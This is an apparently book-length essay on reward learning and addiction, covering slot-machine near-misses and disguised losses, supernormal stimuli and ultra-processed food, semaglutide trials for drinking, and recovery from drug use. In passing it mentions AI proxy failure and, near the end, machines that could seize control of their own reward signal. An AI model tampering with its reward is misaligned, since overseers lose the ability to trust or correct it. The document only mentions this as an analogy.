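The example would fit both a lottery ticket and a slot machine, but they carry different risks. In *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024) combined surveys from dozens of countries and estimated that 46.2 percent of adults gambled in the past year and that 1.4 percent, or about 72 million people, gambled problematically. Among those who gambled, 2.8 percent did so problematically. "Problematic" here means scoring above a cutoff on a questionnaire, which is not a doctor's diagnosis of gambling disorder.

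| What people gambled on | Share of its adult users who gamble problematically |
|---|---|
| Online casino games or slots | 15.8% |
| Casino games | 10.0% |
| Gaming machines, sports betting | roughly 8–9% |
| Instant lotteries | 2.6% |
| Lottery or raffle tickets | 2.0% |

The estimate for online casino games and slots is uncertain, ranging from 10.7 to 21.6 percent. These figures can't show that a product causes the problem, because people who already gamble too much may seek out fast games and play several kinds. Still, lotteries generally keep a larger share of each stake than slot machines do, so the average loss per bet doesn't explain the pattern. Speed might explain it, since a weekly draw gives 52 results a year and a slot machine can give that many in five minutes. The machine's designers also decide what the player sees and hears with each result.

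### Two cherries and a lemon

A near-miss is a losing result that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon when three cherries would pay. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) explain in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* that modern machines choose each result with a random number generator, so a near-miss gives no information about the next spin.

Clark's team had 40 volunteers play a simple machine with two reels. Either the volunteer or the computer chose one of six symbols on the left reel, and the volunteer won 50 pence if the right reel stopped at the same symbol. A sixth of the plays won, and a third missed by one position. Volunteers found these near-misses less pleasant than other losses, but when they had chosen the symbol themselves, near-misses gave them a stronger desire to keep playing, so wanting seems to have increased while liking decreased.

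In brain scans of 15 other volunteers, near-misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the insula, regions that also responded to wins. The striatum responded this way whether or not the volunteer had chosen the symbol, so its response alone can't explain why near-misses increased the wish to play only when the volunteer had chosen.

Clark and colleagues suggest that the player's brain treats the game as a game of skill. An archer whose arrows land just outside the bullseye is improving and has good reason to keep shooting. A learning system that gives some value to near-misses would help the archer but mislead the slot player.

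Near-misses may make people want to play more without making them play longer. Pisklak and colleagues reviewed experiments that measured how long people kept playing and found inconsistent results. In one often-cited study, players who had seen near-misses on 30 percent of spins played about ten times after the wins stopped, compared with six or seven times for players who had seen fewer or more near-misses. But the number of plays varied enormously within each group, and a later team found a comparable effect in only one of three experiments. In another well-known study, every win in the first phase came right after a near-miss, so near-misses actually predicted wins.

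Pisklak's team found no effect of near-misses in their experiments with pigeons and people. Their method may not have been sensitive enough to detect one, since it also failed to show that pigeons would keep responding for a symbol that had reliably predicted food. Near-misses may still add to a machine's appeal, but the evidence that they keep people playing is weak.

### Losses that sound like wins

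On an old slot machine, a player bet on one line of symbols. Modern machines let people bet on many lines at once, and a win on one line often pays less than the total stake. The machine still presents this as a win. In an example from the 2010 study by Dixon's team, a player bets $3.75 across 15 lines and gets $1.25 back. Symbols flash and a chime plays while the machine counts up the payout, although the player has lost $2.50.

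The researchers used a freedom of information request to obtain the design of a real machine, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, and analysed all of its roughly 259 million possible outcomes. The last column below is the sum of the real wins and the disguised losses.

| Lines played | Real wins | Disguised losses | Plain losses | Spins with a celebration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0% | 94.9% | 5.1% |
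| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% | 17.9% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% | 27.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% | 32.6% |

Forty students who were new to slot machines played this machine with 15 lines while the researchers measured how much their skin sweated. They sweated about as much after disguised losses as after wins, and less after plain losses. But their hearts slowed more after real wins than after disguised losses. A designer quoted in the study said that "positive reinforcement hides loss".

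In *The Impact of Sound in Modern Multiline Video Slot Machine Play*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2013) asked 96 gamblers to play 200 spins with winning sounds and 200 without. Both sessions contained the same results in a different order. Most players preferred the session with sound, and the sounds made them overestimate how often they had won.

On the simulated machine in that experiment, players staked 1,800 credits over 200 spins, at 9 credits each, and got 1,605 back, a loss of 195. Someone who noticed every payout but forgot the stake on the 28 spins that were disguised losses would leave out 252 credits of cost and conclude that they were 57 credits ahead. Real players may not make exactly this error. If they did, their learning systems would receive a positive average reward from a losing machine, and further play would make them more confident that they were ahead.

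*Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward-positivity event-related potential* reports that disguised losses produce an electrical brain response associated with reward, which is some direct evidence that they act on the brain as rewards. The disguise depends partly on sound. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) gave disguised losses a negative sound, and players' pauses before the next spin became more like their pauses after ordinary losses.

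### Rats that prefer the noisier gamble

Catharine Winstanley, a neuroscientist at the University of British Columbia, and her colleagues study win cues with a gambling task in which rats choose among several options to earn sugar pellets. Some options give more pellets per win but carry such heavy penalties that a rat earns the most by avoiding those options.

The review *When cues take the wheel* reports that adding lights and sounds to wins reliably shifts rats towards the risky options and makes them less sensitive to punishment, even though the cues don't change what reward any option gives. Rats that already favour risk are especially susceptible. In *Audiovisual cues must be predictable and win-paired to drive risky choice*, Hathaway, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared six versions of the task and concluded that the cues have this effect only if they are predictable and accompany wins,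 so excitement in general doesn't seem to be enough.

It is unclear how this applies to Lobstermania. When a player bets on 15 lines, more than half of the celebrations follow losses, so they should be poor cues for a win. They might still work as cues if the player mistakes those losses for wins, as the students' sweat responses suggest some people do.

### The pull of not knowing

Uncertainty may make a cue more attractive. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which a cue that led to a reward half the time attracted rats more than a cue that always did. Under the learning rule, the uncertain cue should have only half the value of the certain one. The κ model multiplies a cue's learned reward by κ, which represents the brain's present state. To explain the result, κ would have to be more than twice as high for the uncertain cue.

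Recordings from monkeys suggest that the extra pull might come from dopamine neurons that keep firing between a cue and its outcome. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) reports that this firing was highest when the chance of reward was 50 percent and lowest when reward was either certain or impossible. It followed the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of reward. The variance is 0.25 at even odds, about 0.19 when the chance is one in four or three in four, and 0 when the outcome is certain.

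By this measure, a slot machine played on one line is rather predictable, since the player nearly always loses. Lobstermania's 5.1 percent chance of a win gives a variance of about 0.05. But if the player's brain counts every celebrated spin as a win, playing 15 lines raises the chance to 32.6 percent and the variance to 0.22, close to the maximum. Disguised losses could make the machine more attractive in a second way, by keeping the player in suspense. This is speculative, because it assumes that the results from monkeys and rats apply to people playing slot machines.

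### Wins and losses in separate files

None of these features explains well why years of losses fail to bring the value of gambling down. Redish and colleagues offered an answer in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007). They started from a weakness Redish had conceded in his model of cocaine, which was that simple decay can't explain how readily a behaviour returns. For example, a rat that has stopped pressing a lever for food may start again almost at once when it returns to the place where it first learned to press it.

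The model adds a second process to the learning rule: the learner sorts its experiences into situations and keeps a separate value for each. When rewards unexpectedly stop, the learner may decide that it is in a new situation and start learning a new value. It then keeps the old value unchanged and can use it again when the old situation seems to have returned.

This is usually sensible. Someone who finds the bakery shut on a Sunday shouldn't expect less bread on Monday. But every spin of a slot machine has the same odds, so there are no situations to tell apart. The gambler from the first example might decide after his win that the machine has "gone cold". He would then count his losses toward the value of this "cold" situation, which starts at 0.

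| Losses since the win | One file: value of playing | Two files: value when "hot" | Two files: value when "cold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.52 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −0.17 | 1.52 | −0.67 |
| 20 | −0.97 | 1.52 | −0.99 |

With one file, twenty losses leave him expecting to lose nearly his whole stake. With two, he learns just as much about losing, but the value he gives to playing a hot machine does not change. If he walks in the next evening feeling lucky, he starts from 1.52 again. He keeps this value as long as he can find a reason the losses didn't count, such as a bad machine or a bad day.

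The model explains his return better than his sitting through the twenty losses, since it gives a cold machine a negative value from the first loss. To chase his losses, he would also have to expect the cold spell to end soon. People do see differences between plays where there are none. Clark's volunteers rated their chances of winning higher when they had chosen the symbol themselves, although the odds were the same. That makes the idea plausible, but it isn't evidence that compulsive gamblers keep separate values as the model describes.

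### Sensitization without a drug

Robinson and Berridge devised their theory to explain drug addiction, but they now think some vulnerable people could also become sensitized through activities such as gambling. If they are right, gambling would be an unusually clean test, because there is no drug to damage the brain or reduce its dopamine receptors.

Rats exposed to uncertain food rewards later respond more strongly to amphetamine and take more of it, much like rats that have already had the drug. Gambling cues produce unusually strong responses in the reward circuits of compulsive gamblers, and amphetamine releases more dopamine in people with gambling problems than in people without them.

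Some of the studies that Linnet reviews support this. In one, 15 people with gambling disorder showed more activity in the ventral striatum than 16 people without it when they expected to gain. In another, 18 people with the disorder played a card game in which some decks pay off in the long run and others don't. Those who chose good decks about half the time released the most dopamine. Linnet interprets that rate as the point of greatest uncertainty. The comparison group showed no such pattern. Researchers often report a shortage of dopamine receptors in people addicted to drugs, but they have not found one in gamblers.

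Responses to winning are harder to interpret. In a study of 12 people with gambling disorder and 12 without, winning produced less activity in the ventral striatum of those with the disorder, and least in those with the worst symptoms. Linnet takes this as a sign of reduced liking, which would suit a theory that separates liking from wanting. But the theory also holds that dopamine doesn't produce liking, so a weak response in a dopamine-rich region is poor evidence of how much someone enjoyed a win. A gambler who fully expected to win would also show a weak response, because the prediction error would be small. The study that found stronger anticipation found no difference between the two groups' responses to results.

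All these groups were small, and the strong dopamine responses might have come before the disorder, as in similar studies of drug users. A better test of whether gambling sensitizes anyone would be to follow new gamblers for several years, as researchers did with the Chicago drinkers.

### Mismatch without a chemical

The second premise of the argument for fixed rewards, that learned values track the reward actually received, fails most clearly for gambling. A gambler can hold a value of 1.52 for a bet worth −0.1, even with an intact reward system and a learning rule that works as it does for food. In the lever example, the value settled because every press brought the same pellet. When results are random and the average loss is small, the same rule keeps producing wrong values, and a learner that records losses separately can keep a wrong value indefinitely.

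The first premise can fail too. When a fanfare makes a $2.50 loss register as a gain, the reward signal favours something it wasn't meant to. Correcting the gambler's arithmetic wouldn't be enough then, because the arithmetic starts from a false reward.

Whether the third premise fails depends on whether uncertainty alone can sensitize the wanting system, making it more reactive. This is still unsettled. If it can, then an activity can alter a person's reward system just through what they see, hear and win, and keeping drugs out of the brain would not guarantee that the system stays fixed.

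## Foods richer than those the reward system evolved with

Sugar and fat supply energy that a hungry animal needs, and their pleasant taste probably evolved for that reason. No inborn drive exists to favour losing a bet, even if a gambling machine rewards the loss with a chime. People can still eat enough sugar and fat to harm themselves, without any drug or any loss disguised as a win.

### Beetles on beer bottles

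In the mid-twentieth century, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen found that animals sometimes respond more strongly to a crude exaggeration than to the real thing. Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at a red spot on a parent's bill. In his experiments, they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers, which are shore birds, tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own. Biologists call these exaggerations supernormal stimuli. No gull has a bill like the red rod, so natural selection never favored chicks that ignored one.

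Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, described male jewel beetles in Australia that tried to mate with beer bottles. They suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps attracted the males. In a test recounted in WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), six males mounted bottles and stayed until the researchers removed them. One beetle held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had long been dry, so beer wasn't the attraction. The test involved only bottles, so it doesn't show that males prefer them to females.

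The beetles made this mistake because their inborn response relies on a few signs of a female, which were reliable until people began throwing bottles out of cars. Human eating depends much more on learning, but it also starts from a few crude signs.

### Sweetness as a stand-in for nourishment

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of problem proxy failure. In one of its examples, French officials in Hanoi who feared plague paid residents in 1902 for every rat tail they delivered. The tails were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal of having fewer rats. Rats without tails soon appeared in the city, and some residents began breeding rats for the bounty.

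For diet, John and colleagues name nutrition and health as the goal, and the reward from sweetness and saltiness as the proxy. The tongue can detect sugar, but it can't measure a meal's long-term effect on health. The appeal of fat fits the same pattern.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inborn rule gives one point of reward for each unit of sweetness and one for each unit of fat.

| Food | Sweetness | Fat | Reward | Energy |
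|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fig | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Nuts | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Doughnut | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Diet cola | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For someone who knows only figs and nuts, reward always matches energy. Diet cola breaks this match because it brings the reward of a fig without the energy. A doughnut preserves the match, since it contains twice as much energy as a fig and twice the reward would be appropriate in a famine. Its reward is a bad guide only for people who already have all the energy they need. A proxy can therefore remain accurate and still become a bad guide because what it measures is no longer scarce.

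Foods rich in both sugar and fat are also rare in nature, as Darcey, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Brain dopamine responses to ultra-processed milkshakes are highly variable*. The simple rule in the table would rarely have gone wrong on them before people learned to make them.

John and colleagues argue that proxies fail partly because they reflect a limited set of environments, those in which an animal evolved or an AI system was trained. They add that pursuing a proxy makes failure more likely, because it favours whatever raises the proxy most easily. Nobody in Hanoi had a reason to breed rats until the officials paid for tails. Similarly, a company that keeps whichever recipes sell best could end up with foods that people overeat, without intending to.

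The theory explains how food could mislead appetite, but it doesn't predict which foods will do so or by how much. A food also has to stay attractive as the stomach fills if it is to cause overeating.

### Five hundred extra calories a day

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) tested this with ultra-processed foods, made mostly from cheap industrial ingredients and additives. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for four weeks, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered them about twice as much food as they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked. The meals on both diets contained similar amounts of calories, sugar, fat, salt and fibre.

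People ate an average of 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. Over two weeks on each, they gained 0.9 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other.

Participants didn't find the ultra-processed meals significantly more pleasant. Their higher intake of these meals has simpler explanations than more wanting without more liking. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, by about 17 calories a minute, and may have eaten too much before they felt full. Excluding drinks, the ultra-processed food also had about 85 percent more calories per gram. The two diets matched on paper partly because the researchers had dissolved extra fibre in the drinks.

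People may also have eaten more on the ultra-processed diet to get enough protein. They ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets, but it made up a slightly smaller share of the ultra-processed food, so they had to eat more to reach that amount. Hall and colleagues calculate that this could explain at most half of the extra calories. If it explains any of them, a normally working drive for protein led people to eat too many calories.

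The difference in intake between the diets might not last. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell over the two weeks, although people still ate 459 more calories a day on it in the final week. Intake was nearly the same on the one day a week that people spent in a sealed room that measured their energy use. On those days, which had their own menu, they ate about 2,650 calories on the ultra-processed diet and 2,630 on the other.

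Other trials have found smaller effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, 55 adults in England ate an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for eight weeks each, both following official nutritional advice. They lost about 1 percent of their weight on the ultra-processed diet and 2 percent on the minimally processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in which 43 young men ate no more on a mostly ultra-processed diet than on one with almost no such food. But the men lived at home, and the researchers had no objective check on whether they kept to their diets. "Ultra-processed" is a broad label, and how much people overeat probably depends on the particular foods.

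### A milkshake before a brain scan

Darcey's team, which included Hall, detected no dopamine release on average when 50 adults drank a 418-calorie vanilla milkshake. The team was testing a popular explanation for overeating, that rich food releases a drug-like surge of dopamine. They scanned each person after an overnight fast and again after the milkshake, using raclopride, the tracer from the studies of Parkinson's patients. People's responses varied widely, but not in proportion to their body fat.

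Stimulant drugs reduce tracer binding by about 10 to 20 percent, and the study should have detected an effect that large. Nicotine reduces it by only about 5 percent, and some studies have found no significant effect. The result is therefore good evidence that a milkshake has a smaller effect than stimulants such as cocaine, but its effect could still be as large as nicotine's.

Darcey's second scan would also have missed the dopamine response to taste, because it began half an hour after the first sip. In an earlier experiment, ten people sipped milkshakes during a scan, and their dopamine rose when they tasted the drink and again later, after they had swallowed it. Carnell, Steele and colleagues (2023), in *Milkshake Acutely Stimulates Dopamine Release in Ventral and Dorsal Striatum*, did report dopamine release in a pilot study, but Darcey and colleagues suspect that positive results in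 such small studies may be due to chance.

Participants whose scans suggested dopamine release rated the milkshake's pleasantness at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 48 among the rest, and they wanted more of it. But across the whole group, neither pleasantness nor wanting was significantly correlated with the dopamine response, so a link is only a possibility for later studies to test.

### The dispute over food addiction

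Ashley Gearhardt, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, is a leading defender of the view that some foods are addictive. She helped create the Yale Food Addiction Scale, a questionnaire that applies the criteria for drug addiction, such as failed attempts to cut down, to eating. In 2022 she and Alexandra DiFeliceantonio argued that highly processed foods meet the standards the US Surgeon General used in 1988 to judge tobacco addictive. They said people eat these foods compulsively, the foods affect mood through the brain, and people and animals will work to get them. They also compared the fast delivery of refined sugar and fat to the way a cigarette delivers nicotine.

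Darcey and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 percent of adults outside clinics meet the criteria for food addiction. They say their scans don't cast doubt on the experience of people who struggle to control what they eat. They excluded anyone with a history of disordered eating, so their study left out the people most relevant to Gearhardt's argument.

Critics object that nobody has found an ingredient in food that is addictive in the way nicotine is. In 2014 Johannes Hebebrand and colleagues proposed the term "eating addiction" instead of "food addiction", because they thought the evidence pointed to a behaviour and not to a substance. The questionnaire may also largely identify people with binge eating disorder, which often accompanies high scores.

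The lack of an identified addictive ingredient matters less if addiction doesn't require a substance, as gambling suggests. But that makes it harder to say the food itself is addictive. Animal experiments don't settle the question. Most rats choose sweetened water over cocaine, but a strong preference doesn't show that they can't stop. If the food is the cause, changing recipes should help most people who overeat compulsively, but they may still need treatment if the problem is mainly a way of eating, such as alternating between strict dieting and bingeing.

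### Turning down appetite

Another approach is to change the appetite instead of the food. The gut releases a hormone called GLP-1 after a meal. Semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, mimics this hormone and reduces hunger. It therefore acts on an innate drive, partly by signaling to the brain that food has arrived when it hasn't.

Many people who take a GLP-1 drug say they also drink less alcohol. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of the drinkers who started one said they had cut back within three months. Some of them might have cut back anyway, since people often change several habits when they try to lose weight.

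Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults who weren't seeking treatment for their drinking. After about eight weeks, the researchers offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Those on semaglutide drank less, with a medium to large effect, but this comparison includes only the 25 people with complete results. In daily life, the semaglutide group craved alcohol less than the placebo group and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. They didn't drink on fewer days, and their average intake over all days was not significantly lower.

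*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial in Copenhagen. All 108 patients had obesity, wanted treatment for their drinking and were offered cognitive behavioural therapy. Half received semaglutide, at up to about five times the dose in Hendershot's laboratory test.

| Change after 26 weeks | Semaglutide | Placebo |
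|---|---|---|
| Share of days with heavy drinking | −41.1 points | −26.4 points |
| Alcohol drunk in 30 days | −1,550 g | −1,026 g |
| Craving score (0 to 30) | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Alcohol marker in blood (µmol/L) | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Body weight | −11.2 kg | −2.2 kg |

Patients in both groups began with about 17 heavy drinking days in 30. By the end, the semaglutide group had about 5 and the placebo group about 9. The placebo group reported drinking almost half as much alcohol as before, but the marker in their blood hadn't changed, so they may have overstated their improvement. The marker did fall in the semaglutide group, which makes the drug's benefit more believable.

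Many patients could probably guess which treatment they were getting. Nurses gave them blindfolds and headphones so they wouldn't notice the click of the semaglutide pen, but 57 percent of the semaglutide group felt nauseous, compared with 7 percent of the placebo group. Five people left the placebo group because they had gotten a prescription for semaglutide.

It is also unclear why the drug reduces drinking. Alcohol contains calories, so it may be less rewarding to someone who isn't hungry. This would fit the old finding that hungry rats work harder to have their hypothalamus stimulated. Or the drug may weaken wanting more generally. Klausen and colleagues point to an earlier trial in which a similar drug, exenatide, weakened the brain's response to pictures and other cues for alcohol. They doubt that nausea explains the effect, because the nausea usually passed.

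Cigarettes could help decide between these explanations, since they contain no calories. In Hendershot's trial, smokers on semaglutide cut down more than smokers on placebo, but the trial included only 13 smokers. Klausen's trial had 31 smokers and found no such difference. Patients on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, but nearly all of them lost weight, so the trial can't show whether the drug would reduce drinking without weight loss.

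Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026) reports on another trial, in which semaglutide missed the main target and didn't make people drink less often, although they had fewer heavy drinking days. ABC11's *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?* (2026) describes a much larger trial, planned for 622 veterans at 18 medical centres.

### An old rule in a new food supply

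Rich food most clearly violates the first premise of the argument for fixed rewards, that the reward function always favours what it is meant to favour. The other premises can still hold, since someone who eats a doughnut usually gets the reward they expected, and nothing in their brain needs to have changed. By the biological standard, the reward function used to favour eating that kept people alive, and the same function now also favours eating that shortens their lives. Keeping the function fixed therefore preserves the problem, and semaglutide helps because it changes how the drive to eat responds.

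Most overeating can be explained without addiction. The people on Hall's ward ate 500 extra calories a day with no reported cravings or failed attempts to stop, and rich food that they could eat quickly may have been enough to cause this. People who repeatedly binge despite wanting to stop are much more like the man looking for a new dealer. The evidence that food has altered their reward systems is weaker than it is for cocaine, but stopping is harder for them in one way, because they can't give up eating.

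## People who avoid drugs, use them moderately or quit

People can refuse drugs, and most who try an illegal drug never become addicted to it. If a false reward signal were enough to cause addiction, many more of them should become addicted.

### How many users become addicted

*Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, 2011) used a national survey in the United States to estimate the risk of becoming dependent on a drug after first using it. "Dependence" was then the psychiatric term for addiction, and it required more than withdrawal symptoms. Drug Policy Facts quotes the paper's ten-year figures.

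| Drug | Users surveyed | Dependent within ten years | Dependent at some point in life | Years until half the cases had appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15,918 | 15.6% | 67.5% | 27 |
| Alcohol | 28,907 | 11.0% | 22.7% | 13 |
| Cocaine | 2,259 | 14.8% | 20.9% | 4 |
| Cannabis | 7,389 | 5.9% | 8.9% | 5 |

Nicotine is the exception, since about two thirds of its users eventually become dependent. After ten years, though, it looks barely riskier than cocaine.

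The figures include people who tried a drug only once or twice, so the risk for regular users is probably higher. The figures also depend on memory. *Probability and Correlates of Dependence Among Regular Users* (2016) notes that researchers in such studies typically ask people to look back over their whole lives.

According to figures Robinson and Berridge cite, 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted. But fewer than 4 percent of patients prescribed opioids for pain go on to use drugs problematically, so the risk depends on much more than the type of drug.

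Rats vary too, as did the mice that split into two groups after identical brain stimulation. In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats take cocaine for about three months, then tested whether they kept seeking it when it was unavailable, how hard they would work for it, and whether they continued despite shocks. About 17 percent scored high on all three tests. That share depends on the cutoff, which counted roughly the top third of rats on each test as high scorers, so its closeness to the human figure for cocaine means little. The overlap between the tests is more informative, because only about 4 percent of rats would have scored high on all three if the signs were unrelated.

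### Soldiers who left heroin behind in Vietnam

In 1971 two members of Congress claimed that 10 to 15 percent of American servicemen in Vietnam were addicted to heroin. The government feared that these men would still be addicted when they came home, and asked the sociologist Lee Robins to find out whether they were. Hall and Weier (2016) describe her findings in *Lee Robins’ studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans*.

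Robins's team interviewed a random sample of enlisted men eight to twelve months after they returned from Vietnam and checked their answers with urine tests. In Vietnam, 34 percent had used heroin, and about 20 percent had used opiates heavily enough to go through withdrawal for two days or more. Since coming home, 10 percent had used heroin, and just under 1 percent had become addicted again. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* gives the rate as 5 percent because it counts only the men who had been addicted in Vietnam, about a fifth of the sample.

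Many people didn't believe the result. In other American studies, more than 90 percent of treated heroin addicts had relapsed within a year.

Most of the men said heroin was still easy to get back home, where they lived. But $6 a day had bought nearly pure heroin in Vietnam, while $20 at home bought a bag that was about 10 percent pure. Most users in Vietnam had smoked or sniffed it, and only 9 percent had injected it. At American prices, injecting was the most efficient way to use it, which put many people off. The veterans also said they feared addiction, arrest, illness and the disapproval of their families and friends.

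Hall and Weier warn against using the study selectively. Most of the soldiers had used heroin less than daily and for under a year, so their habits were milder than typical American addicts' habits. The few who became addicted again and sought treatment relapsed as often as other patients. Some men also seem to have gone back to alcohol. About a quarter had been heavy drinkers with symptoms before Vietnam and a sixth while there, but more than a third had a serious alcohol problem three years after their return.

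### Quitting without treatment

The psychologist Gene Heyman thinks the veterans were less unusual than they seemed. *Addiction and Choice* (Heyman, 2013) uses a survey of more than 42,000 Americans to show how long addiction usually lasts. Half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine were no longer using it at a harmful level four years after their dependence began. For cannabis it took six years, and for alcohol sixteen.

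For each drug, a roughly constant share of the people still dependent quit every year. The rate works out at about 16 percent a year for cocaine but only about 4 percent for alcohol. After twelve years, these rates would leave one person in eight still dependent on cocaine and 59 percent still dependent on alcohol.

Only 16 percent of those who were dependent at the time of the survey were in treatment, even counting self-help groups. People who quit often mention money, the law, or wanting their children or parents to respect them. Heyman thinks experts came to see addiction as chronic because, until the mid-1970s, they studied almost only patients, who are the least likely to quit on their own.

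He also argues that drug-induced changes in the brain don't make quitting harder once dependence has begun, because the chance of quitting doesn't fall as the years pass. But if those changes were complete by the time people became dependent, they could make quitting harder by the same amount every year without making the chance of quitting fall.

Some of these recoveries may not be real. *Addiction as a brain disease revised* points out that repeat interviews don't always produce the same diagnosis, so a person can seem to recover because of a diagnostic error. Other people counted as recovered may never have been addicted in a strict sense. When *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* applied a stricter definition to an older survey, the recovery rate for alcohol fell from 60 to 37 percent.

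Many people with severe addictions stop. *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health* followed heroin-dependent Australians, nearly all of whom were using heroin at the start. After 18 to 20 years, 24 percent had used it in the past month. That figure excludes anyone who had died, and there had been no further improvement since the eleventh year.

### Sweet water, company and money

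Whether someone gives up a drug depends partly on what else they can have. Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose eight times a day between an infusion of cocaine and 20 seconds of access to saccharin-sweetened water. Ninety-four percent preferred the saccharin. They still did when the experimenters made the cocaine dose six times larger, delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, or required eight lever presses instead of two for either reward. Eleven rats had first taken cocaine for six hours a day until their daily intake more than tripled, but none of them preferred cocaine to saccharin.

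Cocaine raises dopamine in the ventral striatum much more than sweet water does. The rats had also become sensitized to cocaine, at least as measured by how much it made them run about. So a large dopamine surge and sensitization together were not enough to make the rats prefer cocaine, which is hard to explain with theories that rely on either.

Rats also give up drugs for company. *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* describes a method for testing this that Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues published in 2018. Two rats first live together, then one chooses between a drug infusion and access to the other. *What does a dollar mean to you?* reports that in a 2021 experiment, every rat chose company over cocaine every time, unless the company came after a long delay or with a punishment.

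Alcohol may be different. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* lists similar results for heroin and methamphetamine, but its own rats almost always chose alcohol, whether the other rat was a cagemate or a stranger.

Researchers have tried paying people to stay off drugs. In contingency management, patients earn small payments or prizes for drug-free urine samples. In 1991 the psychologist Stephen Higgins and his colleagues found that cocaine users who could earn such payments stayed off the drug longer than users in a 12-step programme. The paid group also got different counselling, so the payments may not fully explain the difference. In 1994 Higgins's team gave 40 patients the same counselling and offered vouchers to only half of them. Patients offered vouchers went an average of 11.7 weeks in a row without cocaine, compared with 6.0 weeks for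 the others.

These results may make severe addiction look easier to overcome than it is. According to *Friend of the Devil*, a cardinal feature of human addiction is that drugs win out over natural rewards in the late stages. Eleven heavy users is also a small group. Even if one rat in six would choose cocaine over anything, a group of eleven would have a 13 percent chance of including no such rat. In earlier studies that Lenoir and colleagues discuss, most monkeys chose high doses of cocaine over dry food, even while losing a lot of weight.

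The alternatives to drugs that rats are offered in a cage are also unusually good. A rat gets sweet water within two seconds of pressing a lever. A man who lost his job over cocaine can't get the job back by staying clean for an afternoon, and his sister may take a year to trust him again.

### Refusing a drug one has never tried

Many people turn down cocaine without having tried it, so they cannot have learned to avoid it from a bad experience with the drug. But the thought of taking it may remind them of things they have already learned to dread, such as an uncle going to prison or their parents' reaction. One learned goal can therefore prevent another from forming. Byrnes applies the same reasoning to machines that could seize control of their own reward signal.

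This restraint depends on how much weight people give to distant consequences when the drug is close. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, who has studied this problem since the 1970s, proposes in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024) that addictions differ from ordinary goals in that people prefer them only temporarily. On this view, someone who steadily preferred cocaine to everything he lost by using it would have an unusual goal rather than an addiction.

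One explanation for temporary preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value steeply over the first stretch of delay and more gently after that. If a reward of size A is D days away,

value now = A / (1 + kD)

where k sets how steep the discounting is. Suppose k is 1. The man expects someone to offer him cocaine at a party, where it would be worth 5 to him. If he stays clean, he will pass a drug test three days later and get a job worth 10.

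| Days until the party | Value of the cocaine | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.50 |

A week before the party, he sincerely prefers the job. At the party, he values the cocaine twice as highly, although he has learned nothing new about either.

Delay alone can't produce this reversal under the learning rule from earlier, because the rule discounts by the same factor γ at every step. If γ is 0.9 per day, at the party the job is worth 7.29 and the cocaine is worth 5. A week earlier both values are lower, but their ratio is the same.

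Someone who expects to change his mind can limit his choices beforehand, which psychologists call precommitment. Ainslie found in 1974 that some pigeons would peck a key whose only effect was to remove a later temptation. Deleting his dealer's number works for the man because it adds delay. Suppose he has no other source, and finding a new dealer takes two days. When the temptation comes, the cocaine is worth 5 / 3 = 1.67 to him, less than the 2.50 he gives the job, so he doesn't start looking.

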